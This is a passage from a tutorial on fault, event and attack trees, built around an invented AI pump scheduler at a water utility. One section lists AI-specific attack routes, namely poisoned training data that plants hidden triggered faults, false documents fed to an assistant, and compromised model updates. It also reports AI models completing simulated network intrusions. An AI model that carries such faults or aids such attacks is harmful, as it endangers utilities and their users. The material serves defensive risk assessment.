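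Operators can also become worse at catching errors when errors are rare, because someone who has approved a thousand good schedules has little reason to study the next one closely. Suppose the operator checks the schedule carefully on half the days and accepts it unchecked on the rest. If the miss rate is 0.2 on the days with a careful check, the overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the probability of the top event more than doubles, to 0.00073. A supplier could halve the scheduler's error rate and still leave the district worse off if operators responded by no longer checking its schedules.

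The size of this effect is assumed, and a company would need to measure it in its drills. The drills should include days when the operator is tired or busy, and should record how long each check took and whether it succeeded. One possible remedy is to have operators write down roughly when they would run the pumps, before seeing the AI's schedule, so that they have something to compare it with.

An AI assistant that summarises the schedule for the operator could undo this protection. If it uses the same demand forecast as the scheduler, it will tend to approve schedules that are wrong because the forecast is wrong. The relevant number is the probability that the operator misses an error in a schedule the assistant has approved, and this could be far above 0.2.

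### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some researchers doubt that probabilities of this kind mean much for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. They think this assumption fits AI systems poorly, especially language models in open-ended settings, because these systems can fail in ways that hide the error and their decision logic is opaque.

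They are mainly concerned with misuse and loss of control of the most advanced systems. The objection is weaker for a pump scheduler, which has one task, a fixed form of output and a measurable definition of failure. It applies more strongly to a language-model assistant in the control room, which might be asked anything, so the company could not list the kinds of input that an operational profile requires.

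Defenders of numerical estimates can also argue that a company has to decide what to improve, and will compare likelihoods informally if it doesn't do so in writing. If so, the practical dispute is about what form the numbers should take.

The most direct way to avoid false precision is to give a range. If the probability of a wrong schedule could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the probability of the top event on an ordinary peak-demand day ranges from about 0.00014 to 0.0022.

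| Wrong-schedule probability | Top event | Reduction from halving the limit check's miss rate | Reduction from halving the fallback rule's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00014 | 7% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.00033 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.0022 | 47% | 2% |

This range is too wide to support a promise to customers, but the company can choose which barrier to improve without knowing the exact probability. It only needs to know whether the scheduler is wrong on more than about 0.34% of peak-demand days. If so, the limit check is the better barrier to improve; if the scheduler is wrong less often, the fallback rule is. By the 3/n rule, showing that the scheduler is below this threshold would take nearly 900 failure-free days.

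Where data are missing, analysts turn to expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors give broad bands of risk instead of single values and must record their assumptions. They also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. A company could check its experts by asking them about quantities it can later verify, such as how many schedules next month's limit check will reject. An engineer whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time needs wider ranges. Good answers to such questions are still weak evidence that an expert's estimates will be accurate for an event that nobody has seen.

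The most cautious option is to use the tree without any probabilities. The analyst can still find single events that would cause the top event, shared links that defeat several barriers, and branches with no barrier at all. For a language-model assistant, this may be the only defensible use. But analysts who rank cut sets without numbers usually put those with the fewest events first, which would give the wrong order for the pumping station. The most likely of its five minimal cut sets, in which a wrong schedule gets past both the limit check and the operator, contains three events, so it would rank below the three sets that contain two.

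## Event trees: working forward from a first failure

The pumping station's fault tree ends with the tank running dry. It leaves out what happens next, such as whether the data centre that relies on the district's water overheats, and the cases where somebody catches a wrong schedule in time. An event tree covers both because it starts from one failure and follows it through each barrier to every outcome.

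Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists the steps of an event tree analysis. The analyst defines the first failure, identifies the barriers meant to deal with it, draws the tree and describes each sequence of events. The analyst then estimates how often the first failure happens and how likely each branch is, and calculates how often each outcome occurs.

### Choosing the initiating event

An event tree gives the initiating event a frequency and each later branch a probability. In this example, the scheduler sends a wrong schedule once a year. That number is invented, like the others for the station, but it is consistent with the fault tree, in which the scheduler was wrong on 1% of 20 peak-demand days, or 0.2 times a year. The other 0.8 wrong schedules a year fall on the remaining 345 days, when lower demand makes a wrong schedule less likely to empty the tank.

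An ordinary disturbance can matter more as a starting point than a dramatic one, such as a burst main. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that the risk from the nuclear reactors it examined came mainly from ordinary disturbances, not from the pipe ruptures that had long preoccupied safety engineers. The US offshore drilling regulator BSEE (2017) explains in a guide to risk assessment that these disturbances are less severe but happen often, so the systems that deal with them have to be very reliable.

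One tree can cover several initiating events if they are equivalent, which BSEE says includes having the same effect on every later barrier. The limit check may respond in the same way to a schedule that underestimates demand and one based on an eight-hour-old tank reading. But if a fault in the mobile link caused the old reading, that fault may also block the operator's correction, so the two cases need different probabilities even if they use the same tree diagram. A missing schedule needs its own tree because the fallback rule is the barrier that handles it.

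### Putting the barriers in order

If the tank is full at 6 a.m. and the wrong schedule leaves the pumps off all day, the tank will run dry at about 2 p.m.

| Barrier | When it must act | Probability of success if earlier barriers have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check rejects the schedule | 6 a.m. | 0.9 |
| Operator corrects the schedule | Before about 2 p.m. | 0.796 |
| Neighbouring zone supplies water | By about 2 p.m. | 0.7 |
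| Data centre keeps cooling by other means | By about 3 p.m. | 0.8 |

The order of the barriers matters because each one acts only on the cases that earlier barriers did not stop. The order also determines how much time is left for later barriers. An operator who spends the morning deciding whether the schedule is wrong may have only minutes to open the valve to the neighbouring zone.

The same operator does both jobs, and someone who overlooked the wrong schedule in the morning may still think all is well by midday, although the low-level alarm gives them another chance to notice. The company should therefore estimate the 0.7 from drills in which the operator has already failed to notice the wrong schedule. Testing whether the valve opens on command would give a much higher figure.

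*Safety Graph* (2026) includes timing in its formal definition of an event tree, which has one initiating event, an ordered set of barriers and a series of time steps. The paper covers industrial control networks, but a water company could do something similar by writing a deadline beside each barrier. Without deadlines, the tree looks the same whether the operator has eight hours or 20 minutes to act.

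### Multiplying along the branches

To find the frequency of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the initiating frequency by the probability of each branch on the way to it.

| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check catches the wrong schedule | 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Operator corrects it | 1 × 0.1 × 0.796 | 0.0796 |
| Neighbouring zone supplies the district | 1 × 0.1 × 0.204 × 0.7 | 0.0143 |
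| Taps run dry, data centre keeps cooling | 1 × 0.1 × 0.204 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.0049 |
| Taps run dry, data centre loses cooling | 1 × 0.1 × 0.204 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.0012 |

This tree has only five outcomes, although four barriers that can each succeed or fail could combine in 16 ways. Once one barrier succeeds, the later ones are not needed, so the analyst leaves out their branches.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* recommends checking that the outcome frequencies add up to the initiating frequency, as they do here. This check would expose a shortcut that BSEE describes, in which software gives every success a probability of 1 because failures are usually rare. With that shortcut, the outcomes in this tree would add up to 1.13 wrong schedules a year instead of one.

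The last step is to group the outcomes, and how to group them depends on who will use the result. For the district's residents, the first three rows are the same, because water keeps flowing. Their taps run dry 0.0061 times a year, or about once in 163 years. The data centre's owner cares mainly about the outcome in the last row, which happens about once in 817 years. The water company might keep the operator's corrections separate, since it can expect one about every 13 years and could learn from each.

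### Using a fault tree for each branch

The operator's 0.796 comes from two basic events in the fault tree. It is the chance that the operator notices the wrong schedule (0.8) multiplied by the chance that the link is working later in the day (0.995).

BSEE recommends the same approach for any complex barrier, with the barrier's failure as the top event of a small fault tree. The label has to be specific, as in the main tree, so this branch needs "no override arrives in time for a wrong schedule that the limit check missed" rather than "operator fails".

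What counts as success can also depend on conditions. In one of BSEE's examples, a drilling vessel needs four of its six thrusters to hold position in calm weather but all six in extreme weather. At the pumping station, the neighbouring zone has no water to spare on peak-demand days, so the 0.7 averages two very different situations.

The analyst can separate them by adding a branch, ahead of the barriers, for the kind of day. BSEE uses a similar branch for an oil well, where the chance of sealing it depends on whether drill pipe, casing or nothing is in the way. Here, 20% of the year's wrong schedules fall on peak-demand days, when opening the valve cannot help. On other days, the neighbouring zone must fail to supply water 12.5% of the time to keep the overall failure probability at 30%.

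- **Peak-demand days:** 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.204 = 0.0041 times a year
- **Other days:** 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.204 × 0.125 = 0.0020 times a year

The total is still 0.0061, but two-thirds of it, 0.0041, now falls on peak-demand days. That figure matches the fault tree, where the two cut sets that include a wrong schedule have a combined probability of 0.000205 on each of 20 days.

### When two barriers need the same link

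Suppose a wrong schedule has passed the limit check and is running when a storm cuts off the town's electricity. The generator starts, so the pumps have power, but the schedule still keeps them off. The operator can override the schedule or open the valve, but both commands need the mobile link. The outage disables the mobile mast with probability 0.5. If the link works, the operator misses the wrong schedule with probability 0.2, and the neighbouring zone fails to supply water with probability 0.3.

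| Treatment of the link | Calculation | Probability that both barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Added to each barrier separately | 0.6 × 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Counted once | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 | 0.53 |

The correct answer is 0.53, almost nine times the figure that ignores the link. The figure in the middle row comes from including the link in both barriers' fault trees but then multiplying the results as if each barrier had its own mast.

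*Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes a general solution, which is to calculate each state of the shared parts separately. The analyst can then multiply the barriers' probabilities within each state of the link, provided the barriers share nothing else. In the event tree, the link gets its own branch before the override and the valve. If the link is down, the analyst can skip the branches for both.

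On an ordinary day, the shared link has only a 0.005 chance of being down, so it hardly matters. The probability that both barriers fail is 0.0647 when the analyst counts the link once and 0.0619 when the analyst gives each barrier its own link. A company that checked only ordinary days could reasonably conclude that the shared link was harmless.

The 0.5 is invented and may be too low for a long power cut. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimates in *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) that about 20% of British mast sites have backup power for at least an hour and 5% for at least six hours. If the chance of losing the mast were 0.8, the probability of both barriers failing would be 0.81. But about 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours. If the tank were full at the start, the link would usually return before the taps ran dry, although the operator would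 have less time to use it.

Buying a second mobile connection from another network might not help. Power cuts during Storm Arwen in 2021 disrupted thousands of mobile sites in Britain and affected all four networks. A landline to the valve would be better if it kept working. The override's failure probability would still be 0.6, but the valve's would be 0.3, so the probability of both failing would be 0.18. However, British phone providers are replacing traditional landlines with services that run over broadband, so the company would need to check how long the new line works without mains power.

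A company may also struggle to find out how long the mast it relies on would last on backup power, because Ofcom treats mast locations and backup arrangements as commercially confidential. In Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026), a minister says the government does not know what proportion of masts serving rural areas have backup power. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, Ofcom's updated guidance sets no fixed number of hours of battery backup for mobile sites.

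A wrong schedule gets past the limit check once every 10 years on average, so if long power cuts affected 1% of days, the two would coincide by chance about once in 1,000 years. A storm that disrupts both the demand forecast and the grid would make them coincide more often.

### Other ways in which barriers share parts

Analysts outside the AI field have often treated barriers as independent without showing that they were. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, operators of similar sites submitted studies that used layer of protection analysis to estimate how likely their tanks were to overfill. This method is equivalent to calculating the path through an event tree on which every barrier fails.

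*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies. Many did not show that their barriers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller appeared to be part of more than one barrier. One study listed a failure of the tank gauge as an initiating event, then relied on alarms from the same gauge to stop the overfill. The reviewers had only the companies' documents and acknowledge that some of their criticisms may be wrong.

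Under a safety standard for the process industries, quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, a device should not serve both the normal controls and the safety system if its failure could create a dangerous situation and also disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

The pumping station's tank sensor could be such a device. If its reading freezes at "full", the scheduler may leave the pumps off, while the operator's screen shows a full tank and the low-level alarm stays silent. Suppose a frozen sensor causes one in ten of the wrong schedules that get past the limit check. If the link works, the probability that neither the override nor the valve helps then rises from 0.06 to 0.154 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06). A separate float switch for the alarm would give the operator a warning that doesn't depend on the sensor.

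Event trees do not require analysts to assume independence, although the Ministry of Defence lists that assumption among the method's disadvantages. The ministry's own guidance makes each branch conditional on the answers to the earlier questions. The mistake is to use a barrier's average failure rate without asking how the earlier failures would change it.

### Following the failure beyond the operator's boundary

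Analysts can also miss a cascade by considering only their own company's property. Chambers and colleagues found that the studies of petrol deliveries by ship left out the reliability of the ship's equipment and of communication equipment such as radios. Yet at one site in their review, which received other fuels, an emergency shutdown involved contacting the ship to stop its pumps.

A water company might similarly end its tree when the taps run dry, because someone else is responsible for cooling the data centre. The last two outcomes would then become one, and the tree would not show that a wrong pump schedule could shut down the scheduler itself or the computers of every other data centre customer.

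The water company doesn't have to model the data centre in detail. BSEE describes a transfer, in which one event tree continues in another and the second tree keeps the full history of the first. That history matters when the trees belong to different companies. If the data centre's owner learns only that the taps run dry 0.0061 times a year, they may assume their backup cooling will have normal electricity. But the taps could sometimes run dry during a power cut, when the backup might not work.

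### Barriers that act late or make things worse

Each barrier in an event tree usually has two branches, but it can have more. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a control valve that opens fully, by 20% or not at all.

The operator's override needs at least one extra branch, because an override sent at 2.30 p.m. is too late to keep the taps running but can still shorten the interruption. Suppose half of the operator's failures are late overrides that restore the water within an hour, before the data centre overheats. The taps still run dry 0.0061 times a year, but half of those interruptions are short, and the data centre loses cooling 0.0006 times a year instead of 0.0012. Counting late overrides as successes would have left the short interruptions out of the results.

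BSEE's tree for an oil well accounts for delay by giving each response its own outcome. If the equipment on the seabed fails to seal the well, a remotely operated vehicle may stop the leak fairly quickly. A capping device takes longer, and a relief well takes longer still, so each outcome represents a larger spill than the one before.

A barrier can also do harm. If the operator opens the valve on a peak-demand day, the neighbouring zone may run short as well. Wrong schedules get past both the limit check and the operator on peak-demand days 0.0041 times a year. If the operator opens the valve in half of these cases and this always causes a shortage next door, the failure spreads to a second zone about once in 490 years. A tree with only "supplies water" and "does not supply water" would leave out this outcome, so the valve needs a third branch for "both zones run short".

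Some barriers do harm by acting when nothing is wrong. A tree that starts from a wrong schedule can't include these cases, so they need their own trees. BSEE gives the accidental disconnection of a drilling rig from its well its own tree, although disconnection is normally an emergency measure. An accidental disconnection also cuts communication with the equipment that seals the well, so the driller can no longer intervene.

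At the pumping station, the equivalent is an operator who overrides a good schedule. If this happened on 1% of days, it would happen three or four times a year, more often than the scheduler sends a wrong schedule. Most of these overrides would probably be harmless. But if the limit check applies only to schedules, there would be one fewer barrier to stop a harmful override than to stop a mistake by the AI. An attacker could also try to provoke a harmful override with a false alarm.

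## Attack trees: mapping deliberate interference

In the pumping station's event tree, the scheduler sends a wrong schedule about once a year, on a random day. An attacker who wanted the tank to run dry would choose the day, probably during a heatwave, and pick a schedule that the limit check accepts.

Because attackers can choose which steps to take, analysts often estimate how hard each step in an attack tree would be rather than how often it would occur. They then look for the easiest way to reach the goal.

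### How effort passes up the tree

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and uses the fault tree's gates, OR for alternative steps and AND for joint ones, but the arithmetic is different:

- **OR gate:** take the smallest value below the gate, because an attacker needs only one alternative and would prefer the easiest.
- **AND gate:** add the values below the gate, because the attacker has to complete every step.

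Adding an alternative to an attack tree changes the result only if it is easier than the existing ones, whereas each extra cause under an OR gate in a fault tree makes the top event more likely.

Gates combine other quantities differently. For times, an AND gate adds the values if the attacker works through the steps in turn, but takes the longest if several people work in parallel. For chances of success, if the attacker gets only one attempt, an OR gate takes the highest value and an AND gate multiplies independent values. An attacker who can try every alternative has a better chance of success than the best alternative gives on its own.

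Each step should describe a goal, such as "alter the message". That is enough detail to compare defences, and a tree that explained how to carry out each step would help an attacker who stole it.

### The easiest attack on the pumping station

The attacker's goal here is to make the pumps follow a schedule that delivers too little water, until the tank is empty. The values are in invented units of effort that combine time, money and skill.

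- **Pumps follow a too-low schedule until the tank is empty** (AND)
  - Get a too-low schedule loaded (OR)
    - Corrupt the demand data: 20
    - Alter the message: 30
    - Take over the supplier's account: 60
  - Pass the limit check: 0 if the schedule is within limits
  - Avoid correction by the operator: 10

The OR gate passes up 20, the smallest of its three values. The AND gate then adds 20 + 0 + 10, so the easiest attack takes 30 units of effort. Passing the check takes no effort because the fixed limits accept some schedules that would empty the tank.

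The table shows how three possible improvements would change the total effort for each path.

| Improvement | Through the data | Through the message | Through the account | Easiest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 70 | **30** |
| Corrupting the data takes 80 | 90 | 40 | 70 | **40** |
| The same, and altering the message takes 90 | 90 | 100 | 70 | **70** |
| Only tighter limits, which take 50 to pass | 80 | 90 | 120 | **80** |

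Protecting the data makes that step four times as hard, but the easiest attack becomes only 10 units harder because the attacker can alter the message instead. Raising the data step's difficulty to 30 would have had the same effect. Once the data and the message are both well protected, the supplier's account is the easiest way in, so raising the difficulty of the other two beyond 60 doesn't make the easiest attack any harder.

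Together, the first two improvements add 120 units of difficulty but make the easiest attack only 40 units harder. Tightening the limits adds 50 units and makes the easiest attack 50 units harder, because every path passes through the limit check and an attacker cannot avoid it by switching paths. The operator's correction also lies on every path, so raising the difficulty of avoiding it from 10 units to 60 would have the same effect.

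These units measure the attacker's effort, so the company also has to estimate the cost of each improvement. Tighter limits might be cheap to program but would reject some good schedules. Relying on them alone is also risky, because if someone found an easy way past the check, the effort needed for the easiest attack would drop from 80 units back to 30. If the company also protected the data and message, the easiest attack would take 120 units, dropping only to 70 with the same bypass.

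### Steps that overlap, and attackers who differ

The schedule and the operator's override both travel over the mobile link. An attacker who can alter messages on that link may also be able to block the override. If so, avoiding correction takes no extra effort on the message path, which then takes 30 units instead of 40, and protecting only the data does not make the attack any harder. Simple addition in the tree overstates the effort for this path because the AND gate adds the effort of avoiding correction to every path. When one step helps with another, it is safer to list the complete paths and add up the effort for each one separately.

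The values also depend on who is attacking. For a dishonest employee of the supplier who already has access to the account, the path through the account takes 10 units, and protecting the data or the message would not change that. Tighter limits would raise the figure to 60, if the employee had no easier way past the check. A company could use the same tree with one set of values for outsiders and another for insiders.

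An attacker may also misjudge the effort a path requires or prefer a familiar method. The easiest path shows where the station is weakest, but a real attack could well take a different one.

### Attack-defence trees and attack graphs

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree that also shows countermeasures, each beside the step or goal it blocks. At the pumping station, a message authentication code would go beside "alter the message", and the limit check would go beside the overall goal. The attacker's ways of defeating a countermeasure can go below it.

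*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version of attack trees that also covers accidental failures. In its small worked example, four minimal cut sets lead to the unwanted event. One defence removes three of them. The other only adds a further condition to the fourth, the failure of a component on which that defence relies.

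They then applied the method to a cloud service for controlling satellites from the ground. Their table lists 22 cut sets, though one can't be minimal because it contains an event that the table also lists as a cut set by itself. A single defence, apparently dividing the network into separate segments, deals with ten of the 22. That count can be misleading, because each of those ten requires two events, while six others have no defence and five of those six require only one event.

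An attack graph shows the order in which an attacker could move through a network. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack path as a sequence in which each step meets the conditions for the next. The attack graph is the collection of all feasible paths. A computer that is useful for several purposes appears once in the graph, whereas an attack tree would repeat it on every branch that uses it.

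An attack tree suits an attack with a single goal and a mix of technical and human steps, and a small team can draw one in an afternoon. Adding defences to the tree makes sense when the team has to choose between them. An attack graph is better for a large network with many routes between the same machines, because software can build much of it from an inventory of the network and published lists of security flaws. A tree is enough for one pumping station, but a company with hundreds of connected machines would probably want a graph too.

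### Removing nodes to find the ones that matter

Herttuainen and colleagues used an attack graph to find which machines were most worth securing. Their example was the attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015, which caused the first blackout confirmed to be the result of a cyberattack. The blackout lasted about three hours and affected up to 225,000 customers of three distribution companies.

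The network's layout was not public, so they reconstructed a simplified version with 11 devices. For each piece of software, they converted published scores of how easily an attacker could exploit its known flaws into probabilities. They then combined these probabilities with the fault tree's OR formula to get the chance of an attacker moving to that software from the previous step. Each additional flaw raises this chance. One flaw at 0.5 would give 0.5, while three would give 0.875.

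To test the effect of securing each device, the researchers set the probabilities for all its flaws to zero, as if it were fully secure, and recalculated the expected impact at the end of the attack. They restored each device before testing the next. Securing an operator-interface computer near the attacker's entry point reduced the impact most, followed by another operator interface and a programmable controller.

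Protecting two of the devices made no difference to the risk of the attacker reaching the final goal, because neither was on a path to it. One was an engineering workstation with 170 of the network's 423 known flaws, more than any other device. The other was a database server with the highest expected impact in the original calculation, about twice that of the next device. A company that chose which device to protect first by number of flaws or by impact score would therefore have left this risk unchanged. The server could still be worth protecting for other reasons, such as the data it holds.

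The ranking depends heavily on where the attack starts. Each further step makes the attack less likely to succeed, so devices near the entry point tend to score high. An attack through a supplier's remote connection might produce a different order. The study also assumes that the network never blocks a move between connected devices, because no realistic data were available.

Herttuainen and colleagues consider their results validated because this method and a separate one from Lockheed Martin both matched the recorded attack. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built the network from reports of the same attack and limited Lockheed Martin's simulated attackers to techniques associated with the group held responsible. A better test would be to predict a network's weak points before anyone had attacked it.

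In the pumping station's attack tree, making it impossible to corrupt the data raises the figure for the easiest attack from 30 to 40. Protecting the message or the account just as completely leaves it at 30. A perfect limit check would close every path in the tree, as would an operator who always corrected the schedule in time.

### Entry points that AI adds

An AI component gives attackers ways to influence a system that a conventional controller doesn't have. Thapa and colleagues describe many of these, including the following:

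- **Training data.** Someone who alters the data used to train a model can leave it with a hidden fault that appears only in particular conditions. The model may pass its tests if those conditions are absent from the test data.
- **Retrieved documents.** A language-model assistant may look up manuals, incident reports or suppliers' notices before it answers, so a false document can lead to false advice. A pump scheduler that reads only numbers doesn't have this weakness.
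- **Model updates.** A compromised update can replace a sound model with a harmful one at every company that installs it.
- **Tool permissions.** An assistant that can only write text has to persuade a person before anything happens. If it can also change schedules or open valves, misleading the assistant may be enough.

Statistical tests used for accidents are less reliable for hidden faults in a model that an attacker can trigger. Three hundred peak-demand days without a wrong schedule support an upper bound on the rate of random errors, but they are weak evidence against a fault that an attacker plans to trigger later.

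In the attack tree, these entry points are usually extra alternatives under "get a too-low schedule loaded". Adding an alternative to an OR gate cannot make the easiest attack harder. Suppose the water company gives an assistant permission to change the schedule, and misleading the assistant takes 15 units. The easiest attack then takes 25 units instead of 30. With the tighter limits it would take 75, provided the assistant's changes also had to pass the check. Removing the permission would eliminate this path.

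Some uses of AI make existing steps in an attack tree easier without adding a new path. Thapa and colleagues warn that staff who paste settings or procedures into an unapproved chatbot may expose this information to outsiders. They add that an attacker who can query a model often enough may be able to copy it and then study the copy unobserved.

Ordinary attack routes still belong in the tree. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. A tree that includes poisoned training data but not stolen passwords would leave out a more common danger.

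### Why the values go out of date

A pump's failure rate may stay the same for years, but the effort an attack takes can change overnight when someone publishes a flaw or releases a better tool. That effort also changes faster for some steps than for others. AI may make the computer work much easier without helping an attacker enter a locked pumping station.

Suppose new AI tools halve the effort of every computer-based step at the pumping station, but avoiding correction still takes 10 units. If the company has protected the data and the message, the easiest attack falls from 70 units to 40. If it has only tightened the limits, the easiest attack falls from 80 to 45. But if the barrier were a float switch wired directly to the pumps to start them whenever the tank was low, an attacker might still need 50 units to defeat it in person, and the easiest attack would then take 70.

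The best public measurements of how fast AI is changing such values come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

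In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

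An analyst can't use these figures to update old values by dividing them by six, because task length doesn't measure the cost of an attack. The measurements are also reaching their limit, since AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. In the May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system, so it is more relevant to infrastructure. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started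 with access to them.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

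The cost also fell quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per success for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that based a cost in its attack tree on weeks of an expert's wages would need to reconsider that figure.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, most of which Help Net Security lists. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding. The network was small, had no real users and lacked one of Windows' usual protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords.

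On the other hand, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

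*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation by Irregular, was more cautious than AISI's and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the head start in AISI's test could also explain some of the difference.

Safeguards on commercial models may delay misuse, but probably not for long. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Values that assume attackers lack access to the best models therefore need review at least twice a year, and each should be recorded with its date and assumptions.

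These tests provide much less evidence about the last step in the pumping station's tree, which is avoiding correction. AISI's December range had no human defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. The water company can test this step itself with the same unannounced drills, using wrong schedules, that it needs for the fault tree.

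## Combining the three kinds of tree

Suppose an attacker forges a pump schedule, the operator fails to notice, and the data centre loses its water supply and overheats. This sequence contains a deliberate act, a human error and a consequence for another company. An analyst can model the whole sequence by joining the trees, so that the result of one becomes an input to another.

| Result | Where it goes | Example |
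|---|---|---|
| Goal of an attack tree | Basic event of a fault tree | An attacker gets a too-low schedule loaded |
| Top event of a fault tree | Initiating event of an event tree | The tank empties |
| Top event of a fault tree | Failed barrier in an event tree | No override arrives in time |
| Outcome of an event tree | New step in an attack tree | After an alarm, the supplier's remote connection is open |

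### Attaching an attack to a fault tree

*Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian, 2009) attaches attack trees to fault trees to study the control systems of critical infrastructure. Its case study is a toxic spill at a chemical plant. The method treats each basic event as something an attacker might try to bring about, according to *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 14 methods for analysing accidents and attacks together.

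The analyst has to choose the attachment point carefully. It is tempting to put the attack beside "scheduler sends a wrong schedule" in the pumping station's fault tree, as another source of wrong schedules. But the limit check would then appear to stop nine attacks in ten, when an attacker would pick a schedule that the check accepts. The attack belongs one level higher:

- **Pumps follow a wrong schedule** (AND)
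  - A wrong schedule gets past the limit check (OR)
    - By accident (AND)
      - Scheduler sends a wrong schedule
      - Limit check misses it
    - By attack: someone loads a too-low schedule within the limits
  - No override arrives in time (OR)
    - Operator misses it
    - Link down later in the day

Only the part of the attack tree about getting the schedule loaded goes into the fault tree. That tree already includes the operator's correction, and counting it twice would make the station look safer than it is.

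### Bow-ties

A bow-tie diagram has a fault tree on the left, an event tree on the right and the event they share in the middle. For the pumping station, the shared event could be the tank emptying on a peak-demand day. The five minimal cut sets would then be on the left and the data centre's cooling on the right. With 20 ordinary peak-demand days a year, the tank empties 0.0065 times a year. The data centre loses cooling in one in five of those cases, or 0.0013 times a year.

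The narrow middle makes the diagram easy to read, but it can hide a shared cause. Suppose a long power cut always disables the data centre's backup cooling as well as the pumps' supply. The cut set containing the power cut makes up 15% of the risk on the left, and in those cases the data centre is certain to lose cooling. The correct figure is then 0.0021 times a year, about 60% higher. An analyst will miss this increase unless they carry each cut set through to the right-hand side separately, rather than only the total.

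The middle can also be an earlier event, such as "a wrong schedule gets past the limit check". The operator then moves from the left side to the right and becomes a barrier in the event tree. A control-room manager would probably find this version more useful because it shows what staff can still do after the first failure.

Kolb and colleagues describe a variant with attack trees attached to the left side. The analyst gives each cut set two likelihood ratings, one for accidents and one for attacks. A company can then see whether a cut set is mainly a safety problem, mainly a security problem, or both.

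### Attack-fault trees

When attack trees are attached only below a fault tree, the model can represent an attack causing a failure but not a failure helping an attack. For example, it cannot represent a power cut disabling an electronic lock and letting an intruder in. Attack-fault trees can represent both because any gate can combine attacks and failures.

*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) introduced the method with three case studies. Software uses the tree to find the most likely attack path, the most costly failure or the expected impact of an attack, if necessary within a given time and budget. It can also identify the attack step that most influences the result. Kolb and colleagues explain that these trees include a gate for steps that must happen in order, and profiles of an attacker's skills and resources.

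At the pumping station, an attacker might secretly disable the generator and wait for a power cut. Until someone noticed, the probability that the tank empties on any peak-demand day would be about 0.0013 instead of 0.000325. The attacker does not have to act on the day of the power cut, so an analyst should not dismiss an attack just because it also needs an unlikely failure. Regular test runs of the generator would limit how long the sabotage could go unnoticed.

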